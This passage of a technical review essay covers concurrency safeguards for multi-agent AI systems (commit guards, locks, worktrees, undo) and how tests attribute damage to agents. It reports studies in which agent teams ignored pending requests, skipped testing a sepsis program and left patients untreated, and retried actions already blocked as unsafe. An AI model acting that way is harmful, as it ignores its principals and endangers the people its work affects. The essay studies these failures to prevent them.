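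Paliskara and colleagues then reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed. With nothing changed, Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of the reruns and Sonnet 5 in 30%. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages, those figures rose to 73% and 62%. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference. The delay in reading messages was therefore one cause of failure, but not the only one, since agents that had the request in context still ignored it in about a third of cases or more.

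### Nobody checks the whole system

An agent team can also build something unsafe even when every member does its assigned part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave a manager and eight coders a shared workspace and asked them to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated only 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in a test group of 100, and discharged everyone else, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

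Single agents mostly favoured catching cases, while teams of the stronger models left more cases untreated. With Claude Mythos Preview, a team caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

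Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. Across the five models, single agents caught a higher percentage of cases than teams, by 24 points. The difference fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

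That adjustment relies on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told how each run had ended. It had to quote evidence for each label, but the outcome could still have influenced the labels. These behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7. The study covers only Claude models.

Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably close the gap between teams and a single agent, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, but it also meant treating more patients.

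Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test whether having the coders work in turn would help. It probably wouldn't help much, because each of the eight coders would still be assigned only its own module. The last coder could see the complete program, but testing it would still be outside its assignment.

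## Which safeguards stop an outdated action, and at what cost?

The most reliable safeguard is a commit guard, a check that the database makes as it applies a write. It works only if it covers everything that could make the action unsafe. Developers can also give each agent a separate copy of the data, but this postpones conflicts. They can lock data while an agent uses it, but long locks keep others waiting. They can also notify the agent of changes, but agents sometimes misjudge the notices.

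### Separate copies

Worktrees keep agents from overwriting each other's files, but they only postpone conflicts until someone merges the branches. Git then reports edits to the same line, but it doesn't detect when one agent changes what a function returns and the other's code relies on the old result.

Worktrees also separate only code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that agents in different worktrees still share databases, network ports and outside services unless someone separates those too. At the online shop, a worktree would have kept the payment-library upgrade from breaking the first agent's tests, but it would not have affected the midnight clean-up job, which works on the live database.

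Even tools that confine an agent to its worktree leave some things shared. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a Claude Code session in a worktree can't edit the main copy of the repository, and the program blocks shell commands unless it can confirm that they will stay out of that copy. But if a user approves a command in a worktree and chooses "don't ask again", the approval usually applies in every worktree of that repository.

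Studies disagree on how much worktrees help. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compared them with a shared folder in which a manager told agents to keep to their own files. On Commit0-Lite, where agents write the missing code of Python libraries, they scored 59.1% with worktrees and 56.1% with instructions. On PaperBench, where agents write code to replicate research papers, they scored 63.3% with worktrees and 55.5% with instructions. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Commit0-Lite comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and agents scored slightly lower with worktrees (63.8%) than with instructions (65.4%).

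The paper's own system, STORM, puts all the agents back in one folder and, like S-Bus, rejects an agent's write if anything that agent has read has since changed. It returns the current text with a list of what changed, then briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. The table shows the average share of tests passed per repository on Commit0-Lite.

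| Model | Single agent | Team with worktrees | Team with STORM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat worktrees with every model. With Sonnet, its lead was largest on repositories whose parts depend heavily on one another (70.9% to 36.3%). But with two of the three models, a single agent did better than a team using either method. Based on the reported cost per point, the Sonnet runs cost about $290 with STORM, $210 with worktrees and $66 with a single agent. The benchmark has only 16 repositories, so a few large gains can move the average a lot.

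Some databases offer branches, which are writable copies that share unchanged data with the original. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) found that these databases are fast at either branching or reading, but not both. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. A newer system, described in *Git4Data* (2026), let 1,000 agents branch a database at once with little overhead per branch, though running all their queries still took a lot of resources.

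*BranchBench* assumes that nobody else is using the database, so it doesn't test merging a branch back into live data, which is the hardest part. Suppose the shop's agent branches the database at 11:50 and repairs 412 orders in its branch. At midnight the clean-up job deletes some of those orders from the live database. Someone still has to decide whether the merge should restore them. A branch also can't isolate effects outside the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one web request can start background jobs, write files and call outside services.

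### Locks

The two database methods described in the first section, locking records and checking for conflicts at the end, become inefficient when an agent thinks for minutes. *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026), a position paper, argues that locks block others for too long and that restarting after a conflict wastes a lot of computation.

Lyu and colleagues measured both drawbacks with pairs of agents whose tasks conflicted. In the locking runs, each agent kept its locks until it finished. Agents tended to read widely at the start, so each soon held a lock that the other needed. These deadlocks occurred an average of 0.81 times per run, and each time one agent had to undo its work and start again. On average, the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast with locking as they did running one after the other.

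Developers can avoid most of the waiting that locks cause by holding them briefly. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that gives each task its own worktree and locks the repository only while it merges. The lock keeps merges from interfering with each other, but it doesn't detect changes that an agent planned from outdated code.

A lock also works only if other programs respect it. A database enforces its own locks on every program that writes to it. A lock file, such as the ones Carlini's compiler agents used to claim tasks, affects only programs written to check for it.

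### Three commit guards on one example

A commit guard doesn't need a lock while the agent thinks, but its designer has to decide which changes should block the action. Zheng and colleagues built a test called ShiftGuard to compare the options across 16 operations in job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access control. For each operation, the test pairs changes that make the action unsafe with similar changes that don't.

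One operation promotes a snapshot, which makes a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent reads version 17 of a record, which shows that the snapshot has passed validation, that it hasn't been promoted, and that policy allows the promotion. Before the agent's write arrives, one of three changes happens.

| Change before the write | Block on any change | Block if the record's version changed | Block if the safety condition no longer holds |
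| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An audit counter changes, version becomes 18 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere, version stays 17 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The safety condition in the last column is that the snapshot has passed validation, is intact and isn't already promoted, and that policy still allows the promotion. Each guard is part of the write command. The database updates the record only if the check succeeds at that moment, so nothing can change between the check and the write.

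### What the guards cost in PostgreSQL

Zheng and colleagues ran all 16 operations on the PostgreSQL database, with a script that made each change at the worst possible moment. The table also includes a separate prior check, in which the program reads the record, checks it and then writes without conditions.

| Safeguard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion | Median time |
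| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate prior check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Block on any change | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Block if the version changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Block if the condition fails | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

These percentages depend on the mix of trials. Of the 3,520 trials per safeguard, 1,600 had an invalidating change, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had none. Writes without a guard were unsafe in every trial with an invalidating change, or 45.5% of all trials. This figure isn't an estimate of the risk in real systems.

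The prior check did no better because the script always made the change just after the check ran. In a second experiment, changes arrived at random while agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds between reading and acting. In one busy setting, 66% of unguarded writes were unsafe, but with the prior check the rate never exceeded 0.2%, because the gap between check and write is usually less than a millisecond. Checking just before writing therefore prevents most accidental races.

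The "safe completion" score overstates how well the stricter guards perform. It counts a trial as complete even if the other writer produced the desired result, which adds about 20 percentage points to each of the three guards' scores. In the 1,920 trials where the agent's action was still safe, the first guard allowed 17% of actions, the second 33% and the third all of them. The record lock has the highest score partly because it made the other writer wait, so many changes that would have invalidated the agent's action happened only after it.

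Blocking a safe action because of a harmless change wastes more time with an agent than with an ordinary program, since each block can trigger minutes of new reasoning. The wasted time also grows with traffic. With 16 other writers and 0.3-second pauses, the version guard blocked safe actions in 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when 70% were.

### Who supplies the version number?

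Some interfaces let an agent specify in its request which version it read. ShiftGuard tested this with 3,456 proposed actions from three small models, and unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of them. When the runtime (the software that carries out the agent's tool calls) kept the version number from the original read, no unsafe writes got through.

All of the failures came from one model, Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different version number from the one it had seen. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its request. If the snapshot then fails validation and the record moves to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion. Larger models copied the number more reliably, but with Qwen3.5-27B, unsafe writes still got through in 1.1% of cases. The model doesn't need to supply the number, because the runtime already has the correct one.

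### Dangers outside the stated condition

The condition guard blocks an unsafe action only if its author anticipated the danger. When Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, the guard allowed the unsafe action in every trial.

- Someone starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The approval for a new access right expires.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same dataset.
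- Another replacement of the same password or key is already under way.
- The shared quota for extra workers runs out.

The two simpler guards caught the three dangers that changed the record itself. They missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota because that information was in other tables. A version guard can therefore catch some problems that nobody predicted, but it also blocks many safe actions.

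Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. For the file deletion, Zheng and colleagues had the guard check for other users of the file. This worked if the new use was already on record, but if another program was recording it at that moment, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first fixed the problem. The lock raised the median time for an uncontested deletion only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, but every program that records a new use has to take it too.

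*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with a refund. An agent plans to refund £80 under a limit of £100. If the limit falls to £90, the refund is still allowed, but if it falls to £50, the agent must not pay. A guard on the order's record can't detect either change because the limit is stored elsewhere. The paper's system, ATR, links each planned action to the facts that justify it and rechecks only the conditions a change could affect. In tests of saved and resumed tasks, it checked an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6 for a full recheck. Developers wrote all the conditions by hand, and the tests involved no language model.

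The ShiftGuard results have similar limits. The races were scripted, most of the models were small, and one team designed both the guards and the scoring rules for the same 16 operations. Stronger models might propose better actions, but they wouldn't change which writes a given condition allows. How well people or models can write complete conditions for a real company's systems remains untested.

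### What should a notice say?

An agent needs to be told why a guard blocked its action, or it may try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models notices about 1,839 blocked actions, none of which was safe to retry. The table shows how often the models retried them anyway.

| Notice | Unsafe retries |
| --- | --- |
| The version changed, with a reading from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
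| The version changed, with the true current state | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the true current state | 5.2% |
| The named condition failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

Llama-3.2-3B accounts for much of this pattern. It still retried 87% of the time when shown the true state, compared with about 5% for the other three models together. Naming the failed condition made a difference of less than five points, the minimum the team had decided in advance would matter.

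The guard would still have blocked these retries, so better notices mainly save time and computation. Without a guard, the only protection is how the agent responds to a notice. In the tests by Liu, Fang and Qian described earlier, many answers were still wrong after a short alert that a file had changed.

### Letting the agent repair its own plan

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, uses notices instead of long-held locks. It assigns the agents an order when they start and is designed to produce the same result as if they had worked one at a time in that order. It requires a declaration of what each tool reads and changes.

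1. The agents work at the same time, and their changes take effect immediately.
2. If an earlier agent in the order changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent.
3. The later agent decides whether the change affects its plan and corrects only the affected steps.
4. If two changes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them itself, using an undo step that each tool prepared before making its change.

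Notices go only from earlier to later agents. Otherwise, two agents could keep invalidating each other's work forever.

In the Kubernetes example from the first section, agent B copied a faulty version of a service just before agent A repaired it. With CoAgent, B received a notice of the repair, saw that only the version in its copy was wrong, and fixed that with one command. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents worked in turn.

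Lyu and colleagues ran ten such conflicting pairs ten times each with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Speed and token use in the table are relative to working in turn.

| Method | Speed | Tokens used | Conflicts or errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locks held until the end | 1.04× | Not stated in total | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Check for conflicts, then restart | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | 5 misjudged notices in 100 runs |

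With no coordination, the agents worked about 1.5 times as fast as when they took turns, but only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent therefore kept most of that speed. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. A stronger model might make this mistake less often, but a commit guard would not depend on the model's judgement.

CoAgent also works only for changes made through its own tools. At the shop, it could coordinate the two agents, but a teammate's edit or the clean-up job would bypass it. Each kind of change needs its own tool, and CoAgent has a separate agent build these. That agent created 25 tools over 71 cloud-repair tasks. Agents using the tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary shell, and cost 14% less. This comparison used a larger DeepSeek model and involved no conflicts between agents, so it shows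 that the tools were affordable but doesn't show whether they prevented harm.

### Actions that no database can hold back

The shop's agent may also email customers or ask a courier to collect parcels. It can check the orders first, but the mail server can't make sending depend on a record in the shop's database. ShiftGuard included a milder version of this problem, in which permission for a write was stored in a separate service. In 9.1% of all trials, someone withdrew permission between the check and the write, and the write went through every time.

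CoAgent delays actions that can't be undone, such as sending mail or making a payment, until every earlier agent in its order has finished. The delay prevents conflicts with those agents but gives up the time saved by working in parallel. It doesn't help if a customer cancels while the message is being sent.

The other option is to repair the effects afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for an exact undo. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, the agent must have permission to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. CoAgent's tools meet the first requirement by saving what they need to undo an action before they take it, for example by copying a database before deleting it.

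An undo can also be an outdated action. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent make a change, added a later change by someone else, and then undid the agent's change.

- Restoring a saved copy of a file erased the other person's later work in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it stopped without changing anything.
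- In Git, undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.
- In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a simple comparison would have reported a perfect undo.

An undo needs its own commit guard because other people may have changed the data since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi reversed a database update only if the row still held the agent's value, which left other people's later edits intact. Their test files and databases were tiny, and each later edit was complete before the undo began, so they didn't test edits made during the undo.

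If an action can't be undone exactly, a further action, called compensation, may make the result acceptable. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. In 1987, database researchers proposed a systematic version called the saga, in which each step of a long job has a matching compensating step. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent systems that use this idea. SagaLLM prepares the compensating steps when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, and a separate agent can undo them.

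Compensation is harder in a shared environment because others may have built on the mistake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with every agent that has acted since. If the shop's agent wrongly marks an order as paid, the warehouse may ship it before anyone notices. Changing the status back won't return the parcel, so the shop would have to ask the customer for it back, correct the stock records and perhaps reopen the month's accounts.

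Some effects have no remedy. For example, deleting a confidential message doesn't make its recipient forget it. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue covers 536 agent tools, of which 203 can change something, and it labels 115 of those irreversible. The labels are uncertain, since Sufi's AI-assisted review matched the catalogue on only 75 of the 148 tools it rated. In most of the mismatches, the review rated the tool's effects as harder to undo than the catalogue did.

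## How can a test tell the agent's damage from other people's changes?

Comparing the environment before and after a run can't, alone, separate the agent's changes from those made by other people and programs. Test builders can also log who made each change, watch items that only the agent should be able to change, or repeat the run without the agent. Each method misses some kinds of damage.

### Where the simple comparison goes wrong

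*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) scores agents on 224 tasks in isolated copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Like ClawsBench, the test compares the databases before and after a run. Each task specifies the changes it should produce and the fields to ignore, such as update times. Any other change, such as deleting an unrelated file, sets the score to zero, even if the agent made most of the required changes.

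This rule catches side effects that a check of the goal alone would miss. But it depends on isolation, which Pysklo and colleagues give as the reason the differences reflect only the agent's actions. In a shared calendar, a perfect agent would score zero if a colleague added a meeting. If the test's builders merely allowed the new meeting, the test would miss an agent that deleted it, because the calendar would look the same as at the start. To catch the deletion, they would have to require the meeting to be there at the end, which means comparing the result with the calendar as the colleague would have left it.

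Suppose a test recreates the night at the online shop with a scripted teammate who edits files while the agent works. The table shows what happens to four files.

| File | At the start | If only the teammate had acted | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order code | Bug | Bug | Fixed |
| Refund code | Bug | Fixed | Fixed |
| Settings | Retry limit 5 | Retry limit 2 | Retry limit 5 |
| Email template | Present | Present | Present |

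The three states are *s* (start), *w* (without the agent) and *f* (final). A before-and-after comparison identifies the files where *f* ≠ *s*, which are the order code and the refund code. The files the agent itself affected are those where *f* ≠ *w*, which are the order code and the settings.

So the simple comparison credits the agent with the teammate's repair of the refund code. If she had broken that file instead, it would have blamed the agent for the damage. It also misses the settings file, where the agent overwrote her new limit with the old one. The retry limit shows why:

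*f* − *s* = (*f* − *w*) + (*w* − *s*), or 0 = 3 + (−3).

The agent's change and the teammate's cancel out, and the comparison sees only the total.

The email template is identical in all three columns, but it would also be identical if the agent had deleted it at 12:10 and the teammate had restored it at 12:25. Neither comparison can detect that damage, so the test also needs a record of what happened in between.

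### Logging who wrote what

In ShiftGuard, the test of commit guards from the previous section, the database logs every write with the actor's name and the record's old and new contents. *ARE* similarly labels each event as coming from the agent, the user or the environment. A log like this would show what happened to all four files. For the settings, it would show the teammate changing 5 to 2 and the agent then changing 2 back to 5.

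ShiftGuard's grader judges an agent's write by the record it replaced, so a later repair can't hide an unsafe write. It judges task completion by the final state, however, and credits a valid outcome whoever produced it. If another program has already promoted the snapshot, the trial can count as complete even though a guard blocked the agent.

That choice makes sense if the test is meant to check whether the company got what it wanted, since an agent shouldn't repeat finished work. But it is a weaker measure of the agent's own contribution. Gaia2 instead scores the agent's own write actions. An agent that found the job already done and sensibly did nothing would therefore fail, unless the task's author had foreseen that case.

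A log records which account made each change, which does little to distinguish the agent's changes from its owner's if both use the same login. The agent therefore needs its own identity. The log also records only the immediate writer. If the agent marks an order as paid and a background job reserves the stock in response, the reservation is logged under the job.

### Watching protected items

Test builders can also include items that no scripted actor will touch and that the agent has no reason to change. If one of them changes, the agent must have changed it or set off something that did. This check needs no log of writes, but it covers only the items the builders thought to set aside. It also can't reveal a lost update, because a lost update can only happen to an item that someone else is changing.

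*ClawMark* detects forbidden actions from the state of the office services, without checking who changed it. This works because only the agent acts during ClawMark's working days. If a simulated manager could approve an insurance claim at noon, a check for early approval would count the manager's approval as the agent's violation.

Scripted changes can also conflict with the grader. For example, an agent might enter the right figure in a spreadsheet, but a scheduled change might overwrite the cell before the grader reads it. Before releasing each task, the ClawMark team looked for such conflicts, which they call "inject-checker races". Two models attempted the task, and a separate agent reviewed the run records for design flaws. The team then revised the task, usually over three to five rounds of review.

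A task also had to produce identical verdicts when its graders ran twice on the same frozen state. This shows that the graders are consistent, but they can still attribute damage to the wrong actor every time. The two models' runs may also not include the order of events that causes a conflict for a third model.

### Repeating the run without the agent

The "without the agent" column comes from research on side effects that predates language-model agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to train agents to avoid unnecessary disruption. They gave the agent a reward *r* for its task and subtracted a penalty for its effect on the environment:

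*r* − *βd*(*s*, *s*′).

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for everyone's changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal, but with two of the three measures of *d*, it learned to take the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. An agent trained on Agent-Diff's score in a shared environment would have a similar incentive to undo other people's edits.

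The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing for the whole run. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. In a software test, the builders can restore the starting copy, run the scripted changes alone and compare the result with the agent's run. This takes little compute when the other actors need no language model. The comparison is exact in a simulator like ARE, which produces the same run each time from the same starting state and random seed. Live software is less repeatable, so SRE-Marathon's comparison with a run without an agent is only approximate.

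The baseline shows what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which isn't always the right outcome. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because an unbroken vase would have counted as a difference from the inaction baseline. So a test also needs a list of the differences that the task is supposed to make.

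### What if colleagues react to the agent?

An inaction baseline can be misleading when other people respond to what the agent does. Suppose the agent asks the teammate whether the shop still needs its old discount codes, and she misreads the question and deletes the current ones. The codes would still exist if the agent hadn't asked, so the comparison attributes the deletion to the agent, even though its question was reasonable and the mistake was hers. Over a long run, one reply can lead to many more edits, until most of the differences from the baseline come from colleagues' responses.

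The stepwise version of the baseline compares the actual state after each action with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only that action. Once the teammate has deleted the codes, they are missing from both states, so the test doesn't attribute the deletion to the agent's later actions.

This comparison misses delayed harm. If the agent schedules a job to delete a table in an hour, the two copies differ only by an entry in a schedule. Krakovna and colleagues address this by letting both copies keep running with the agent idle and comparing what happens. The table then disappears from only one of them.

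Running the copies forward also makes the test attribute the teammate's mistake to the agent again, because she deletes the discount codes only in the copy where the agent asked its question. But the test now links the deletion to one message, so a reviewer can read that message and decide whether it was careless. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the reviewer would have to search the whole run for it.

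The stepwise version avoided both the sushi and the vase problems in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, but those used tiny grid worlds and a perfect simulator. An agent that takes 200 actions would need 200 pairs of copies, each with its own databases and simulated colleagues. Testers could reduce that number by making copies only before actions that delete or overwrite something.

Comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing can also be misleading. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where an idle driver would crash. Spilling coffee in the car then counts as harmless, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, the shop's agent could be halfway through a database change that has stopped the shop from taking orders. If it then carelessly discarded new orders, the comparison might show no damage, because those orders would also have failed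 if the agent had done nothing.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) discusses a problem with stepwise penalties that account for future effects. Such a penalty applies as soon as the agent schedules a job to delete the table, and it remains even if the agent cancels the job. A test that adds up harm step by step would likewise penalise an agent that corrected its mistake in time, so the test should also check what damage remained at the end.

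### Was the agent at fault at all?

Even when the agent's action clearly did the damage, a fault in the test may have caused the failure. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) list three other possible causes: the outside change happened at the wrong moment, the agent never received information the test was supposed to give it, or the grader made a mistake. Before testing any model, they run scripts to confirm that each change happens once, after the agent has been shown the old value, and that the task is still possible. After each run, separate code checks the verdict against the saved evidence.

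In one experiment, the location of a clinic appointment changed after Claude Opus 5 had seen the original one. Opus booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page added nothing, in 2 when the page had a reminder and a link to the original record, and in 15 when it showed the new location. The change was the same each time, so the failures depended heavily on what the page displayed. Nobody had told Opus about the change, so the failures don't show that it ignored a change it knew about.

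These checks don't catch every faulty record. Kadu and colleagues' software accepted none of 26 deliberately corrupted runs in one trial, but in a set generated by outsiders it caught only 25 of 39, while simple log checks caught 4.

To find out whether an outside change caused a failure, a test also has to run the agent without that change, as SWE-Shift does. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that search the live web, where different search results can lead to a wrong answer. It recommends testing agents under matched or replayable conditions and logging what they saw.

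Matched runs of an agent still differ by chance. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compares an agent with and without a defence against attacks, on 400 cases each. Changing only the random seed altered 44 verdicts for the defended agent and 59 for the undefended one. If none of these changes cancelled out, they would move the difference between the two success rates by about 26 percentage points. Many would normally cancel out, but a single pair of runs is still weak evidence about any one case.

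Zheng and colleagues avoid this noise by saving an agent's proposed action and replaying it under different changes and guards. Since the proposal stays the same, any difference in the result must come from the change or the guard. But the agent can't react during a replay, so the test shows what happens if a particular write goes through, not whether the agent would have looked again before sending it.

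### When should the change arrive?

Suppose two agents read the settings file in the second minute. One saves its edit in the fourth minute and the other in the twelfth. If the teammate always changes the limit in the tenth minute, only the slower agent can overwrite her change. The faster agent gets a better score even though it was no more careful.

| When the change happens | Example | What the test holds equal | What can still differ between agents |
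| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At a set time | Gaia2 | The clock | How much work each agent has done |
| At a set step | SWE-Touch on long tasks | The share of the agent's usual number of steps | Which files each agent has read |
| When the agent touches the item | SWE-Touch's main test | Contact with the relevant code | Whether and how often the change happens |

A test with set times measures an agent's speed as well as its judgement. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time models spent generating output, GPT-5 went from behind Claude Sonnet 4 to ahead of it on the time tasks. Neither ranking is wrong, since speed matters in real work, but only the first takes generation time into account.

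If a test makes each edit at a set step, slow servers don't affect when the edit arrives in the agent's work. Tan and colleagues used this rule for long tasks because an agent exploring a large repository might seldom touch the code chosen for the edit. The step depends on how many steps the model normally needs. With three edits, a model that normally needs 40 steps gets the first at step 10, and one that needs 200 gets it at step 50. One agent may have read the relevant file by then, while the other may not have.

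When a test triggers a change as the agent touches something, the change comes when it matters most. This makes agents easier to compare but gives little evidence of how often they would fail in normal use. The timing of the change can greatly affect the result. ShiftGuard's separate check before writing was useless when the change always came just after the check, but it stopped nearly all unsafe writes when changes came at random.

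A touch trigger may also never fire, so a test needs a rule for runs in which the change never happens. Kadu and colleagues count these runs as failures in their insurance experiment but replace them in their clinic experiment. Tan and colleagues keep them, and in 6.4% of their runs with a simulated user, no edit changed the repository.

How a test scores runs in which the change never happens can matter as much as the difference between two models. Suppose the change never happens in 10 of 100 runs, and the agent succeeds in all 10 of those and in 45 of the other 90. Its score is 55% if the test keeps the 10 runs, 45% if it counts them as failures, and about 50% if it replaces them with runs in which the change happens.

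## Do tests without outside changes mispredict real mishaps?

Tests without outside changes probably do mispredict real mishaps, but the size of the error is unknown and its direction is debatable. These tests leave out every mishap that needs an outside change, so they can make an agent look safer than it is. They can also make it look more dangerous than it is, because they leave out the colleagues, reviews and backups that prevent or repair some of the damage.

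### What a prediction needs

Suppose a company sorts its agents' tasks by the outside changes that happened during each one. One category holds tasks with no outside change, another holds tasks with a conflicting edit, another those with a withdrawn approval, and so on. Combinations get their own categories, so each task falls into exactly one. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of tasks in category *k*, and *h<sub>k</sub>* the share of those tasks in which the agent does harm. The overall harm rate is

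*H* = Σ *p<sub>k</sub>h<sub>k</sub>*.

If category 0 holds the tasks with no outside change, a static test measures only *h*<sub>0</sub>. Since the shares add up to 1, its error is

*H* − *h*<sub>0</sub> = Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*(*h<sub>k</sub>* − *h*<sub>0</sub>).

A kind of outside change therefore affects the prediction much only if it is fairly common and also shifts the harm rate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent does harm in 0.5% of tasks without a conflict and 5% of tasks with one. If one task in ten has a conflict, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, nearly double the 0.5% measured in a static test. If only one task in a hundred has a conflict, the overall rate is about 0.55%, and the static test is close enough for most purposes.

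The missing terms can also change which agent looks safer. Suppose agent A does harm in 0.4% of tasks without a conflict and 8% with one, while agent B's rates are 0.6% and 3%. A looks safer in a static test. If one task in ten has a conflict, A's overall rate is 1.16% and B's is 0.84%. B is safer whenever conflicts occur in more than about 4% of tasks. Models did change rank in SWE-Touch, though they were ranked by solved tasks rather than harm.

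The formula also assumes that the tasks in the test resemble the company's own. Outside changes tend to cluster around broken services, where repairs are also risky. A test that inserts the same changes into easy, low-stakes tasks will probably underestimate *h<sub>k</sub>*.

### How often do outside changes happen?

The main figure comes from Tan and colleagues, who found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the coding sessions they analysed. The sessions come from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which open-source developers contributed to by choosing to record their work with a tool called Entire. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

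In that release, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions. The user and the agent both contributed in 33.9%, and the user wrote all of it in 25.0%. The last two shares add up to 58.9%, so the 59.0% figure is probably the share of sessions in which the user wrote a noticeable part of the committed code.

That is very different from the rate of conflicting edits. When the user commits the code, Entire works out who wrote each line, so the user may have written those lines before the agent started or after it finished. In the sessions where the user wrote everything, the agent explained code, helped with debugging or ran Git commands, and may have made no edits that the user's could conflict with. Even edits the user made while the agent was working may not have changed anything the agent had read.

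The data are also least reliable for the sessions most relevant to this question, those in which a user and an agent change the same file at the same time. Baumann and colleagues warn that the records of these changes may show the wrong file contents and list the wrong author.

The length of the agent's turns is a better guide to its exposure. A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% ended within 90 seconds. At the illustrative rate of two changes an hour, the chance of a change during a turn is about 1% for a 20-second turn and 5% for a 90-second one. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and the chance is 84% for a 55-minute turn.

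Most of these users' edits therefore probably came between turns, while the agent was idle. Such edits leave stale state in the agent's context but can't race with its writes. Edits could race with the writes of an agent that works alone for hours, but the dataset contains few turns like that.

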